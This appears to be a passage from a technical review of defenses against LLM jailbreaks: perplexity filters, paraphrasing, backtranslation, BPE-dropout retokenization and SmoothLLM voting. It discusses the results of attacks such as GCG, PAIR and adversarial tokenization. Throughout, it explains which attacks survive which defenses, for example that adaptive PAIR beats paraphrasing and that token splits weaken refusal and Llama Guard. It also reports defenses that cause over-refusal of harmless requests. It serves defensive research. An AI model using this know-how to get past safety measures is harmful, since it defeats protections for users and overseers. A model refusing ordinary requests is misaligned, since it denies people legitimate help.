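COLD-Attack was the only one of the four older attacks with a fluency term. It kept about three quarters of its success rate under the perplexity filter, which stopped the other three completely. It did no better than the others under paraphrasing and SmoothLLM. Its success rate under paraphrasing was 4%, below GCG's 12%, though a gap that small could be chance if the test used 100 requests, as the paper's other comparisons did.

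Fluency and robustness need separate terms in the attack's objective. A fluency term doesn't reward a suffix for still working when its wording changes slightly, so the search can end on a readable sentence that works only in that exact form. That sentence would pass a perplexity filter, but paraphrasing or SmoothLLM would probably disable it.

DJA's results show that some readable suffixes survive all three defenses. Its default version also has a fluency term, but its suffixes for Llama-3-8B averaged 3.16 tokens, compared with 20 for the other attacks. Xiu and colleagues attribute its success to the suffixes being both fluent and short. They argue that a short phrase acts through its meaning, so a paraphrase that preserves the meaning also preserves the attack.

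Random changes are also less likely to hit a short suffix. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, a 15-character suffix stays intact in about one copy in five, and an 80-character suffix in about one in 4,600. But SmoothLLM follows the majority of its copies, so one intact copy in five isn't enough. The short suffix must also work in many of the altered copies, which fits the argument about meaning. Testing short gibberish suffixes would help separate the two explanations, but all the gibberish in this comparison was long.

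DJA also had advantages unrelated to readability. During its search, it sampled responses from the defended model, so it could adapt to the defense, while the older attacks have no such step. DJA could run for up to 30 rounds and needed only one successful response in any of them. GPT-4o judged the responses by the same five criteria that had guided the search. The table also omits the success rate without an attack, and a plain request might occasionally succeed if an attacker sent it 30 times. The 98% and 99% figures therefore probably overstate how well the suffixes would work if an attacker sent each one only once.

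The perplexity filter was the most effective of the three defenses against DJA, reducing the attack's success rate from 100% to 87%, although Xiu and colleagues say that a fluent suffix never triggers it. Some of the suffixes were presumably less fluent than the paper's examples, and a three-token window is narrow enough to catch a single odd word.

### Perplexity is a poor measure of naturalness

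Papers on attacks often cite low perplexity as evidence that their prompts look natural. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, warn against this. They studied attacks on text classifiers, where the aim is to make the classifier mislabel a sentence without a person noticing the change. Their example uses three short sentences scored with GPT-2:

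| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 |
| This film is bad | 237.38 |
| This film is goodd | 1,044.97 |

The third sentence has a one-letter typo and means the same as the first, but its perplexity is almost eight times as high. The second means the opposite of the first, yet its perplexity is much lower than the third's. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would block the sentence with the typo and pass a logit-gap suffix.

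The example is extreme because the sentence is short. If GPT-2 splits the misspelled sentence into five tokens instead of four, the typo adds about 15 to the total negative log-probability. The same typo in a 100-token prompt would raise the prompt's perplexity only from about 33 to 37. A windowed filter would be more sensitive to the typo.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues found the same problem when they tested whole attacks. On a set of film reviews, their attack, Charmer, changed an average of 1.5 characters per sentence, and the altered sentences had a perplexity of 569. TextGrad, which replaces whole words, needed an average of 21.6 character edits but produced sentences with a perplexity of 335. TextGrad's sentences look more natural by perplexity, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a finding by TextGrad's developers that 56.5% of its attacks changed the meaning of the sentence.

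Asking people is a more direct test. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, measured naturalness by whether readers suspected that a computer had altered a text. They also asked whether readers could identify the altered words, and counted grammatical errors, including those the attack introduced. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, the study showed that the leading word-level attacks were perceptible in practice. Basani and Zhang's survey applied a similar test to jailbreaks by asking participants how suspicious each prompt seemed.

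Text that people find strange can also have low perplexity, as the nonsensical attack text in *FLRT* does. The logit-gap suffixes may have a milder form of this problem. They consist of text that the target model would be likely to write, which isn't necessarily what a user would write, and *Logit-Gap Steering* equates lower perplexity with more natural text. A person reading the prompts might notice suffixes that a perplexity filter can't catch.

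## Paraphrasing the prompt before the model sees it

A paraphrasing defense rewords every prompt, including those that a perplexity filter would pass.

### How the suffix gets lost

The defense has three steps:

1. The system sends the user's prompt to a second model, the paraphraser, with a short instruction to reword it.
2. The paraphraser writes a new version.
3. The protected model answers the new version and never sees the original.

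Jain and colleagues adapted paraphrasing from defenses for image classifiers, some of which use a generative model to encode a picture and then rebuild it. This is meant to preserve the subject of the picture while removing the attacker's small changes to the pixels. In one of their text examples, paraphrasing turned a request for a script to hijack a self-driving car into a request for a program to take control of an autonomous vehicle. The protected model had complied with the original request, which included an adversarial suffix, but refused the paraphrased version.

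The paraphraser drops the suffix because the suffix has no meaning to preserve. If the paraphraser keeps only part of it, that part is unlikely to work. The harmful request has a meaning, so it stays in the paraphrased prompt, and the protected model still has to refuse it.

### The 2023 test

Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the paraphraser and limited each paraphrase to 100 tokens. They set the temperature, which controls how random the wording is, to 0.7. They reused the suffixes from their test of the perplexity filter. The table gives the ASR in percent.

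| Model | Suffix, no defense | Suffix, paraphrased | No suffix, no defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79 | 5 | 5 |
| Guanaco-7B | 96 | 33 | 31 |
| Alpaca-7B | 96 | 88 | 95 |

Paraphrasing removed all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and 63 of the 65 percentage points it had added on Guanaco. Every attack on Vicuna that succeeded after paraphrasing had also succeeded before it. According to the paper's text, successful attacks on Vicuna fell from 74 to 5, which doesn't match the 79% in the table. The two figures agree if there were 100 attacks and paraphrasing stopped 74 of them.

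On Alpaca, which rarely refused even without a suffix, there was almost nothing for the defense to remove.

Disabling the suffix can't explain why Alpaca's 88% is still 7 points below its unattacked rate. Jain and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 sometimes recognized a harmful prompt and returned an apology instead of a paraphrase. Alpaca then received the apology as its prompt. An attack on a system that paraphrases prompts therefore has to get past the safety training of both the paraphraser and the target model.

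The same thing probably happened in the tests on Vicuna and Guanaco, where it is harder to see. If the paraphraser refuses a request, the attack fails whether or not rewording would have disabled the suffix. Sending the plain requests through the paraphraser too would have helped separate the two effects, but the comparison does not include that test.

The paraphraser may rarely refuse other kinds of jailbreak. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreaks shared online, also used GPT-3.5 to reword harmful prompts, and the model declined in less than 1% of cases. AdvBench requests state the harm in a single sentence, which is presumably easier to recognize than a long jailbreak. The study tested rewording as a way around an undisclosed safeguard in a later version of GPT-3.5, not as a defense, and found that the safeguard was vulnerable to reworded jailbreaks. Rewording can therefore also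 remove the features a model uses to recognize an attack.

### What ordinary users lose

On the AlpacaEval instructions, paraphrasing lowered performance by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Jain and colleagues suspect that part of the loss occurred because the paraphraser occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information.

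These figures probably understate the loss for longer prompts. A limit of 100 tokens is about 75 English words, so the paraphraser has to condense or cut off longer prompts. Most AlpacaEval instructions fit within that limit, but a pasted contract or a page of code doesn't. Jain and colleagues also expected more damage to prompts that teach the model a task through worked examples.

A higher limit wouldn't help when the exact text of a prompt matters. If a user asks for a proofread, the paraphraser may correct the mistakes before the protected model sees them. Rewording a quotation makes it inaccurate, and changing one name in a program may stop it from working. The user doesn't see the paraphrased prompt, so they can't tell why the answer is wrong.

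*Machine Against the RAG* (2024) studied documents designed to stop a retrieval system from answering, and found that paraphrasing the user's query appeared effective against them. It also warns that automated paraphrasing can significantly change what a query means, which affects the system even without an attack. The change can also help, since a system may be able to answer some questions only after they are reworded.

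The loss would be smaller if operators paraphrased only the prompts that a perplexity filter flags, as Jain and colleagues suggested. Their windowed filter wrongly flagged 8.9% of harmless prompts, so a 10% loss on those prompts would average about 1% overall. The true figure would probably be higher, because such filters tend to flag code and web addresses, which rewording easily damages.

### Attacking the paraphraser

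The paraphraser is a language model, so an attacker can target it too. Jain and colleagues showed in a white-box test that an optimized prompt could make the paraphraser, Llama-2-7B-Chat, return adversarial text unchanged.

This attack is harder in the gray-box case. The prompt has to make the paraphraser copy a string, and the copied string has to work on the protected model. Without the paraphraser's weights or instructions, the attacker has to optimize the part of the prompt that triggers the copying on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. The paraphraser's random choice of words makes an exact copy even less reliable. Jain and colleagues left open how difficult the attack would be in practice.

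Readable attacks that work through their meaning don't depend on exact wording, so they can survive paraphrasing. *Round Trip Translation Defence against Large Language Model Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024) addresses them by translating the prompt into other languages and back. Translation tends to replace specific phrases with more general ones, which may help the protected model recognize a harmful request. Another variant, semantic smoothing, rewords the prompt several ways and takes a vote over the model's responses.

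### Working backwards from the reply

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, start from the model's reply, which the attacker can influence only indirectly. Their defense, backtranslation, works like this:

1. The protected model answers the original prompt. If it refuses, the system returns a stock refusal.
2. If it complies, a second model reads only the reply and guesses the request behind it. When several requests are possible, its instructions are to give the most harmful one.
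3. The system checks whether the guess fits the reply. If it doesn't, the user gets the original reply.
4. If the guess fits, the protected model answers the guess. If it refuses, the system refuses the original prompt too. Otherwise the user gets the original reply.

If a reply lays out a plan for a theft, the guessed prompt will usually be something like a plain request for help with stealing. The guess contains no suffix, so a model with reasonable safety training should refuse it. A harmless prompt keeps its original answer unless the model refuses the guess, whereas paraphrasing changes every prompt before the model answers it.

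The check in the third step uses the first N tokens of the reply, o₁ … o_N:

fit = (1/N) Σ log p(oᵢ | guess, o₁ … oᵢ₋₁)

Wang and colleagues accept the guess only if the fit is above −2. This means the opening of the reply must have a perplexity below exp(2), or about 7.4, when it follows the guessed request. The check prevents wrong guesses from causing refusals of harmless prompts.

They compared backtranslation with paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 on 50 AdvBench requests. The table gives the ASR in percent, converted from their defense success rates. GCG and Liu's AutoDAN used fixed prompts. PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the prompt after seeing each reply, ran once against the undefended model and once against the defended system.

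| Attack | Protected model | No defense | Paraphrasing | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Llama-2-13B | 34 | 2 | 0 |
| GCG | Vicuna-13B | 92 | 16 | 2 |
| AutoDAN | Llama-2-13B | 60 | 0 | 2 |
| AutoDAN | Vicuna-13B | 96 | 70 | 4 |
| PAIR, static | Llama-2-13B | 36 | 10 | 2 |
| PAIR, static | Vicuna-13B | 92 | 20 | 6 |
| PAIR, adaptive | Llama-2-13B | 36 | 46 | 6 |
| PAIR, adaptive | Vicuna-13B | 92 | 96 | 44 |

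Again, paraphrasing stopped most GCG attacks. The 16% that still succeeded on Vicuna-13B may have done so because the suffix survived paraphrasing or because Vicuna would have answered the request anyway. The comparison doesn't include how often Vicuna answers these requests without an attack.

Paraphrasing gave no measurable protection against adaptive PAIR on either of these models. The apparent increase in attack success on Llama-2-13B, from 36% to 46%, is a difference of five requests and could be chance. PAIR needs only the defended system's replies, not the model's weights or any knowledge of the paraphraser. The obstacles that Jain and colleagues saw in the gray-box case therefore protect a system that paraphrases its prompts only from attacks that depend on exact tokens.

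In a separate test of fixed, human-written jailbreaks on Vicuna-13B, paraphrasing raised the success rate of one jailbreak above its rate with no defense. In another example, GPT-3.5 rewrote a PAIR prompt in smoother prose but kept the framing that had made the protected model comply.

Backtranslation did much better on most of these attacks, but adaptive PAIR still succeeded on 44% of the requests to Vicuna-13B. The success rates may all be too low, because only replies that the judge rated 10 out of 10 for harmfulness counted as successes. Wang and colleagues didn't adapt GCG or AutoDAN to either defense. Both attacks need the probability of a chosen reply, which is hard to define for a system with several stages.

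### The price of each defense

Wang and colleagues measured the effect on harmless use with MT-Bench, an 80-prompt test of general answer quality, and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 10.

| Model | No defense | Paraphrasing | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8.71 | 8.43 | 8.60 |
| Llama-2-13B | 7.36 | 7.23 | 7.26 |
| Vicuna-13B | 6.80 | 6.69 | 6.34 |

Paraphrasing lowered these ratings by only 2% to 3%, compared with 10% to 15% on AlpacaEval. The two results may be consistent, because AlpacaEval records which of two answers is better, and a slight decline in quality can reverse many close comparisons while barely changing an average rating.

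Backtranslation lowered Vicuna's rating more than paraphrasing did, even with the check on the guess. Removing the check lowered the rating further, to 6.11, without stopping any additional static PAIR attacks.

On one GPU, Vicuna-13B took an average of 42 seconds to answer an MT-Bench prompt, 45 seconds with paraphrasing and 87 seconds with backtranslation. Most of backtranslation's extra time goes into the second answer, which the user never sees. Generating only that answer's first 20 tokens, enough to recognize a refusal, reduced the average to 50 seconds and raised GCG's success rate from 2% to 4%.

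Backtranslation depends even more than paraphrasing on the protected model's safety training. It would do almost nothing for a model like Alpaca, because Alpaca would answer the guessed request too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and also expect problems with attacks that use ciphers, where the second model may not understand the reply.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later studies disagree about how well paraphrasing works. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), a benchmark of many attacks and defenses, reports that paraphrasing had limited effect on Vicuna-7B and that attack success rates stayed high. In the test by Xiu and colleagues, GCG kept more than a quarter of its success rate even with a newer paraphraser, GPT-4o-mini. A more capable paraphraser isn't clearly a better defense, since it may preserve the meaning of a readable attack more faithfully.

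*SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite of *TeleAI-Safety* for Llama-3.1-8B. Paraphrasing lowered the average ASR of nine attacks from 34% to 0.67%. AutoDAN's ASR fell from 76% to zero and PAIR's from 22% to 2%. The test provides no new evidence on whether paraphrasing stops GCG, because GCG had already failed on every request without a defense.

The same study found major drawbacks. Mia and colleagues sent 200 harmful and 250 harmless plain prompts from XSTest to two models inside an AI agent that could use tools. XSTest is a benchmark whose harmless questions are designed to resemble harmful ones.

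| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, no defense | Llama-3.1-8B, paraphrasing | Qwen3.5-4B, no defense | Qwen3.5-4B, paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered (%) | 2.5 | 6.5 | 3.7 | 10.4 |
| Harmless requests refused (%) | 8.0 | 33.2 | 2.4 | 18.8 |
| Helpfulness score (%) | 65.2 | 32.3 | 66.5 | 29.0 |
| Response time (seconds) | 13.6 | 41.5 | 72.4 | 131.1 |

The refusal rates would probably be lower for everyday questions, but helpfulness fell by half or more on both models. The reworded prompts evidently often failed to convey what the user wanted. This could also explain some of the defense's success against jailbreaks, because a model is less likely to give the harmful answer the attacker wanted if it receives a garbled version of an elaborate prompt.

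The first row of the table is more surprising, because both models answered more of the plain harmful requests after paraphrasing. An attacker would therefore have done better to send the request without a jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 13 requests instead of 5. Part of that increase could be chance, but Qwen3.5-4B shows the same pattern. A paraphraser may soften a blunt request or make it vaguer, and the protected model's safety training may then fail to trigger a refusal.

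*PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes this explanation plausible. It tested 19 attacks on 49 models, and one attack that only changes the grammatical form of the request succeeded 13% of the time on average, the third-highest rate it reports.

Shen and colleagues also found that, without any added defense, all the attacks together succeeded less than 3% of the time on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. On models like these, paraphrasing could stop at most about 3 in 100 attacks, and it would still reword every harmless prompt.

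## Breaking the prompt into different tokens

Unlike paraphrasing, retokenization keeps every character of the prompt and changes only how the text divides into tokens. Jain and colleagues proposed it as a milder defense than rewording or blocking prompts.

### How a tokenizer merges characters

Most current language models split text into tokens with byte-pair encoding (BPE). A BPE tokenizer learns its vocabulary from a large body of text. It starts with single characters and repeatedly adds the most frequent pair of neighboring tokens as a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Earlier merges have priority over later ones.

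To split a new word, the tokenizer starts from the characters and repeatedly applies the highest-priority merge available. *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) illustrates this with the word "unrelated". The tokenizer first merges r and e, then a and t, then e and d, then u and n. Further merges build "ated", "rel" and "related", and the eighth merge produces the single token "unrelated". The tokenizer splits a word the same way every time, so a model normally sees only one of the many possible splits.

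BPE-dropout randomizes this process. Before each merge, it removes each available merge with probability p, and the tokenizer applies the highest-priority merge that remains, or stops if there are none. One run might split "unrelated" into un + relat + ed and another into u + n + relate + d. Setting p to 0 gives ordinary BPE, and setting it to 1 leaves single characters.

Provilkov and colleagues designed BPE-dropout to split text into tokens randomly while training translation models, which then received text split the standard way when translating. The defense instead splits prompts randomly for a model trained on standard tokens. Jain and colleagues expected this mismatch to disrupt an adversarial suffix more than ordinary text. A suffix might depend on an exact combination of tokens, whereas the model should be able to read ordinary words in pieces because its training data included misspellings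 and odd fragments.

A dropout rate of 0.4 leaves almost no suffix with all its tokens intact. Suppose each of a suffix's 20 tokens is a separate word of at least two characters. When the only merge left is the one that completes a word, dropping it leaves the word split. Each word therefore stays whole with a probability of at most 0.6, and all 20 stay whole with a probability of at most 0.6^20, or about one in 27,000. If the attack needed its exact tokens, this defense would return the success rate to its level without an attack.

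### The 2023 test

Jain and colleagues tried dropout rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, the two models they had used to optimize the suffixes. They added Falcon-7B because its vocabulary is different. Each result is an average of four runs, since the splits are random. A dropout rate of 0.4 worked best on Vicuna and Guanaco, and the table gives the ASR in percent at that setting. Some ASRs without the defense differ by a percentage point from those in the paraphrasing test.

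| Model | Suffix, ordinary tokens | Suffix, dropout | No suffix, ordinary tokens | No suffix, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79 | 52 | 6 | 11 |
| Guanaco-7B | 95 | 52 | 31 | 33 |
| Falcon-7B | 70 | 78 | 78 | 73 |

On Vicuna, the suffix raised compliance by 73 percentage points with ordinary tokens and by 41 with dropout. On Guanaco, its effect fell from 64 points to 19. Retokenization removed 44% of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and 70% on Guanaco, while paraphrasing removed nearly all of it on both models.

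Exact tokens evidently matter, but they can't fully explain why the suffixes work, because the suffixes kept much of their effect even when retokenization could have left hardly any of them intact. The broken tokens still contain the same characters, so a model that can recognize an ordinary word from its pieces may recognize parts of the suffix in the same way.

Falcon complied more often without the suffixes than with them, so the defense had no attacker advantage to remove. Jain and colleagues treat the rise from 70% to 78% as no change.

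Higher dropout rates can make a prompt unintelligible. In an example with a rate of 0.8, Vicuna replied that it wasn't sure what the user was asking. This reply counts as a failed attack, but a harmless user could get the same one.

At a BPE-dropout rate of 0.4, the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 54.41 to 47.64 on Vicuna and from 53.23 to 48.94 on Guanaco, relative losses of 12% and 8%. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 10% and 15% on the same models, so retokenization was not clearly less harmful to performance.

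Retokenization also makes the input longer. Provilkov and colleagues found that a dropout rate of only 0.1 made text about 1.25 times as long, and a rate of 0.4 must lengthen it more. The extra tokens require more computation and take up space in the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once, so a document that nearly fills the window might no longer fit.

Retokenization had similarly mixed results in a later test on smaller models. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reports that it reduced the average ASR to nearly 20% for most attacks and worked particularly well against GCG, but that the ASR stayed between 20% and 60% on some models, including the StableLM family. The defense also impaired the models' understanding of prompts, which may account for some of the failed attacks.

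Papers sometimes use the name "retokenization" for different defenses. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) used a dropout rate of 0.2 and cited for that choice Jain and colleagues, who had found 0.4 best. The lower rate leaves more of the suffix's original tokens intact.

### Understanding survives better than refusal

Retokenization can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests that have no adversarial suffix. With dropout, the share of these requests that Vicuna answered rose from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues concluded that safety training works well when requests are tokenized normally but poorly when their tokens are broken up. At a dropout rate of 0.4, the evidence for this is thin, since Guanaco's rate of answering rose by only 2 points and Falcon's fell by 5. Jain and colleagues also drew on results at other dropout rates, where Guanaco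 became about as likely to comply without the suffix as with it, and they checked by hand that the replies were coherent.

Later research found that models understand unusual tokens well. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 20 benchmarks, splitting the text at random or into single characters. The table shows the percentage of its ordinary performance that each model kept.

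| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1 | 62.0 |

Models that did better with ordinary tokens also kept more of their performance under retokenization, so it may hurt stronger models less. Finer splits generally did more damage. On AlpacaEval, random splits lowered the win rate by 2 to 6 points, close to the losses of 4 and 7 points in 2023, although the reference answers were different.

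Zheng and colleagues traced this robustness to instruction tuning, the stage of training when a model learns to answer requests. Before that stage, models recognized the retokenized words but often replied with nonsense. After instruction tuning, Llama-3.1-8B could repeat a retokenized word correctly 92% of the time. But when given a misspelled word and a correctly spelled one in unusual tokens, it identified the misspelled one only 56% of the time, close to guessing. The model apparently processes a retokenized prompt much like one full of typos.

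Refusal is less robust. In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) studied three open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They first split one harmful request into tokens at random in many different ways, much as the defense would. The models tended to comply least when the request was tokenized in the ordinary way.

They then searched for the split of the same text that made an agreeable reply most probable. They scored the replies with StrongREJECT, which gives 0 to a refusal and up to 1 to a useful harmful answer. On AdvBench, the average score with ordinary tokens was about 0.02 on all three models. With the optimized splits, it rose to 0.28 on Llama 3, 0.15 on Gemma 2 and 0.21 on OLMo 2. GCG suffixes scored lower than the optimized splits on Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

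Geh and colleagues attribute the difference between understanding and refusal to how much training each receives. A model learns meaning from an enormous amount of text, and some of that knowledge carries over to unusual tokens. Safety training uses comparatively little data, nearly all of it with ordinary tokens, so refusal carries over less.

They suggest converting every input back to its ordinary tokens, which is the reverse of BPE-dropout. A service that accepts only text already does this, since its tokenizer decides how to split the prompt. Adding dropout would remove that protection. An attacker still couldn't choose the tokens, but could resend the same request and get a new random split each time. The 2023 test reported the average over four runs, not how many requests succeeded in at least one run.

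Unusual tokens can also weaken a separate safety classifier. Llama Guard missed 3% of the AdvBench requests in their ordinary tokens and 16% in the splits that Geh and colleagues had optimized against Llama 3. An operator who uses both retokenization and a classifier should therefore give the classifier the prompt in its ordinary tokens.

### The words that trigger a refusal

Breaking some words weakens refusal much more than breaking others. Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, measured the gap between refusing and agreeing logits, as *Logit-Gap Steering* did. They made a total of more than 520,000 single-character substitutions across four models, throughout about 50 harmful requests. Every substitution changed the tokens, but only 13% to 25% changed the gap by more than one logit. These were mostly in words that made the request recognizably harmful.

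BPE-dropout breaks words without regard to their meaning, so its effect on refusal probably depends on whether it breaks a word that triggers refusal. That could explain why the average unattacked rate rose only slightly in 2023.

Changing a character also misspells the word, which BPE-dropout doesn't do. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues made other small changes that added tokens without splitting the harmful words. On the one model they tested, these changes moved the gap less than half as much as changes that split those words, so the splitting itself seems to matter.

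They also searched 30,000 examples in three public safety-training datasets and found no deliberately fragmented prompts. This fits Geh and colleagues' explanation, though developers' own training data may differ.

Models that reason before answering may be less vulnerable. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning first, attacks with altered characters succeeded on 1.5% of 200 requests, compared with 5.5% without reasoning. Li and colleagues think the reasoning recovers the request's meaning before the model refuses or complies.

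### A suffix of single characters

An attacker who expects retokenization can use a suffix whose tokens can barely be split further. Jain and colleagues optimized suffixes made only of individual characters separated by spaces, so dropout can at most split a character from the space before it. The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Model | Dropout rate | Single-character suffix | Original suffix | No suffix |
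|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0 | 7 | 79 | 6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.4 | 11 | 52 | 11 |
| Guanaco-7B | 0 | 77 | 95 | 31 |
| Guanaco-7B | 0.4 | 50 | 52 | 33 |
| Falcon-7B | 0 | 87 | 70 | 78 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.4 | 81 | 78 | 73 |

Under dropout, the single-character suffix did no better than the original on Vicuna and Guanaco, and slightly better on Falcon. This is weak evidence that the defense is robust, because on Vicuna the new suffix had almost no effect even with ordinary tokens. The search had failed there even without the defense. Single characters give the search far fewer choices at each position than a full vocabulary does.

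The attack was also only partly adaptive, because Jain and colleagues optimized it without dropout. On Guanaco, its success rate fell from 77% to 50% even though dropout could hardly change the suffix. Dropout still changed the tokens of the harmful request, and the suffix may have worked only when the request had its ordinary tokens. A stronger test would optimize the suffix's average effect over many random splits of the whole prompt.

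The attacker hardly needed to adapt, because the original suffix, found with no defense in place, still succeeded on 52% of requests to both Vicuna and Guanaco.

### Training on broken tokens

Jain and colleagues suggested using BPE-dropout during fine-tuning so that a model would learn to refuse harmful requests however they were split into tokens. Later studies have tested parts of this idea.

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to answer questions about the letters in words. After ordinary fine-tuning, its accuracy was 94% with ordinary tokens and about 30 points lower when the text was split at random. Fine-tuning on randomly split text did not lower accuracy on ordinary tokens, and several versions of it reduced the loss from random splits to less than a point. When an attacker chose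 the worst splits, accuracy fell to 6% after ordinary fine-tuning but only to 70% after the best random method. They mostly used random splitting methods other than BPE-dropout, but report consistent findings in a comparison with it.

*Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) further trained models with BPE-dropout and tested them on seven tasks. Moderate dropout rates improved performance, but high rates made it worse, especially on the more complex tasks.

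These experiments measured whether models gave correct answers, not whether they refused harmful requests. Li and colleagues ran the closest test of refusal. They altered characters in half of the harmful training prompts and paired them with refusals, then attacked each model with up to 200 altered versions of every request. The table shows the results for four models in percent, including refusals of harmless requests, which were measured on XSTest.

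| Model | ASR before training | ASR after | Harmless requests refused before | Harmless requests refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0 | 29.5 | 7.2 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0 | 30.5 | 11.2 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 13.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 66.8 |

Gemma became much harder to attack, but it also refused two thirds of the harmless requests. Llama's result looks better, with a lower ASR and few extra refusals. However, Li and colleagues caution that differences under 10 points are within the disagreement between their judges, and other training runs on Llama made it refuse more broadly. A second method, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, avoided the broad refusals but didn't reliably lower the ASR.

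Li and colleagues trained only small add-on sets of weights, so more extensive training might work better. They also altered characters instead of using BPE-dropout, and left the tokenizer unchanged when testing the models. Broad refusals would be a bigger problem in a system that applied dropout to every prompt, because a model that had learned to refuse broken text would also refuse ordinary users.

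## Randomly altered copies and a majority vote

BPE-dropout gives the model one randomly split version of each prompt, so an attack succeeds if the suffix still works in that version. Randomized smoothing creates several random versions and follows the majority of the results, so a single version in which the suffix still works has much less effect on the outcome.

### From noisy pictures to altered prompts

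The method comes from research on image classifiers. To make a classifier f harder to fool with small changes to a picture x, randomized smoothing replaces it with

g(x) = the label c for which Pr[ f(x + noise) = c ] is highest

The system adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The noise largely hides a slight change to the picture, so the change can shift the vote only a little. If one label wins by a wide margin, the operator can prove that no change below a certain size would alter the result. That size depends on the noise level and the margin, which the operator can estimate for each picture. The proof covers any change below that size, including changes made by attacks that nobody has invented yet. The method takes hundreds or thousands of classifications per picture.

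The proof doesn't apply directly to text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes that the proof relies on Gaussian noise, which isn't well defined for discrete symbols. A letter can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel can be made 1% brighter.

SmoothLLM keeps the copies and the vote but changes whole characters instead of adding noise:

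1. The system makes N copies of the prompt, typically no more than 20.
2. It alters q% of the characters in each copy at random. An insertion adds a random character after each chosen one, a swap replaces the chosen characters, and a patch replaces one unbroken stretch of text.
3. The model answers every copy.
4. A judge labels each response 1 if it looks like a successful jailbreak and 0 if it doesn't.
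5. If more than half of the labels are 1, the vote is 1. Otherwise it is 0, so a tie favors the defense.
6. The user gets a randomly chosen response whose label agrees with the vote.

The alterations can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the system doesn't know whether there is a suffix or where it starts.

The judge in the GCG experiments used string matching, so any response without a stock refusal phrase scored 1, even a helpful answer to a harmless question. The vote therefore measures whether the model refused most of the copies. If it refuses 8 of 10 copies of a harmful prompt, the user sees a refusal. For a harmless question that the model answers in 8 of 10 copies, the user sees one of those answers, which the model wrote for a version of the question full of typos.

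### The probability that the vote stops an attack

Let α be the probability that one altered copy fails to produce a jailbreak. The system alters each copy independently, so the number of copies that fail follows a binomial distribution. The defense works if at least half of them fail. Robey and colleagues call the probability of this the defense success probability (DSP):

DSP = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

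where t runs from N/2, rounded up, to N, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. The table gives the DSP for three values of α.

| α | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.640 | 0.367 | 0.245 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.623 | 0.588 |
| 0.8 | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

With α at 0.8, the attack succeeds 20% of the time against a single altered copy and 0.6% of the time against ten. With α at 0.4, using ten copies instead of one raises the attack's success rate from 60% to 63%, and using twenty raises it further. Voting amplifies whichever outcome is more common among the individual copies. The improvement at N = 2 comes from the tie rule, which requires the attack to succeed on both copies.

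Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, give a general condition for any defense of this kind. The DSP is at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / (2N) )

The margin by which α must exceed one half shrinks as the number of copies grows. For a DSP of 95% with ten copies, the condition sets α at about 0.89 or higher. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight and state it as a requirement, but the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, because the binomial sum already reaches 95% at an α of about 0.70.

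### Where α comes from

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails if at least k of the suffix's characters differ from the original and succeeds otherwise. Then α is the probability that a random alteration changes at least k characters of the suffix.

Suppose the prompt has m characters, m_S of them in the suffix, and the system swaps M of them, where M is q% of m rounded down. Then

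α = Σ [ C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M) ] × D(i)

where i runs from k to the smaller of M and m_S. The expression in brackets is the probability that exactly i of the swapped positions fall in the suffix. D(i) is the probability that at least k of those i positions really change. It is usually close to 1, because a random character from the 100 in use matches the old one only 1% of the time.

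The formula in the original paper has C(M, i) where it should have C(m_S, i), because the term counts suffix positions. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) uses the correct term.

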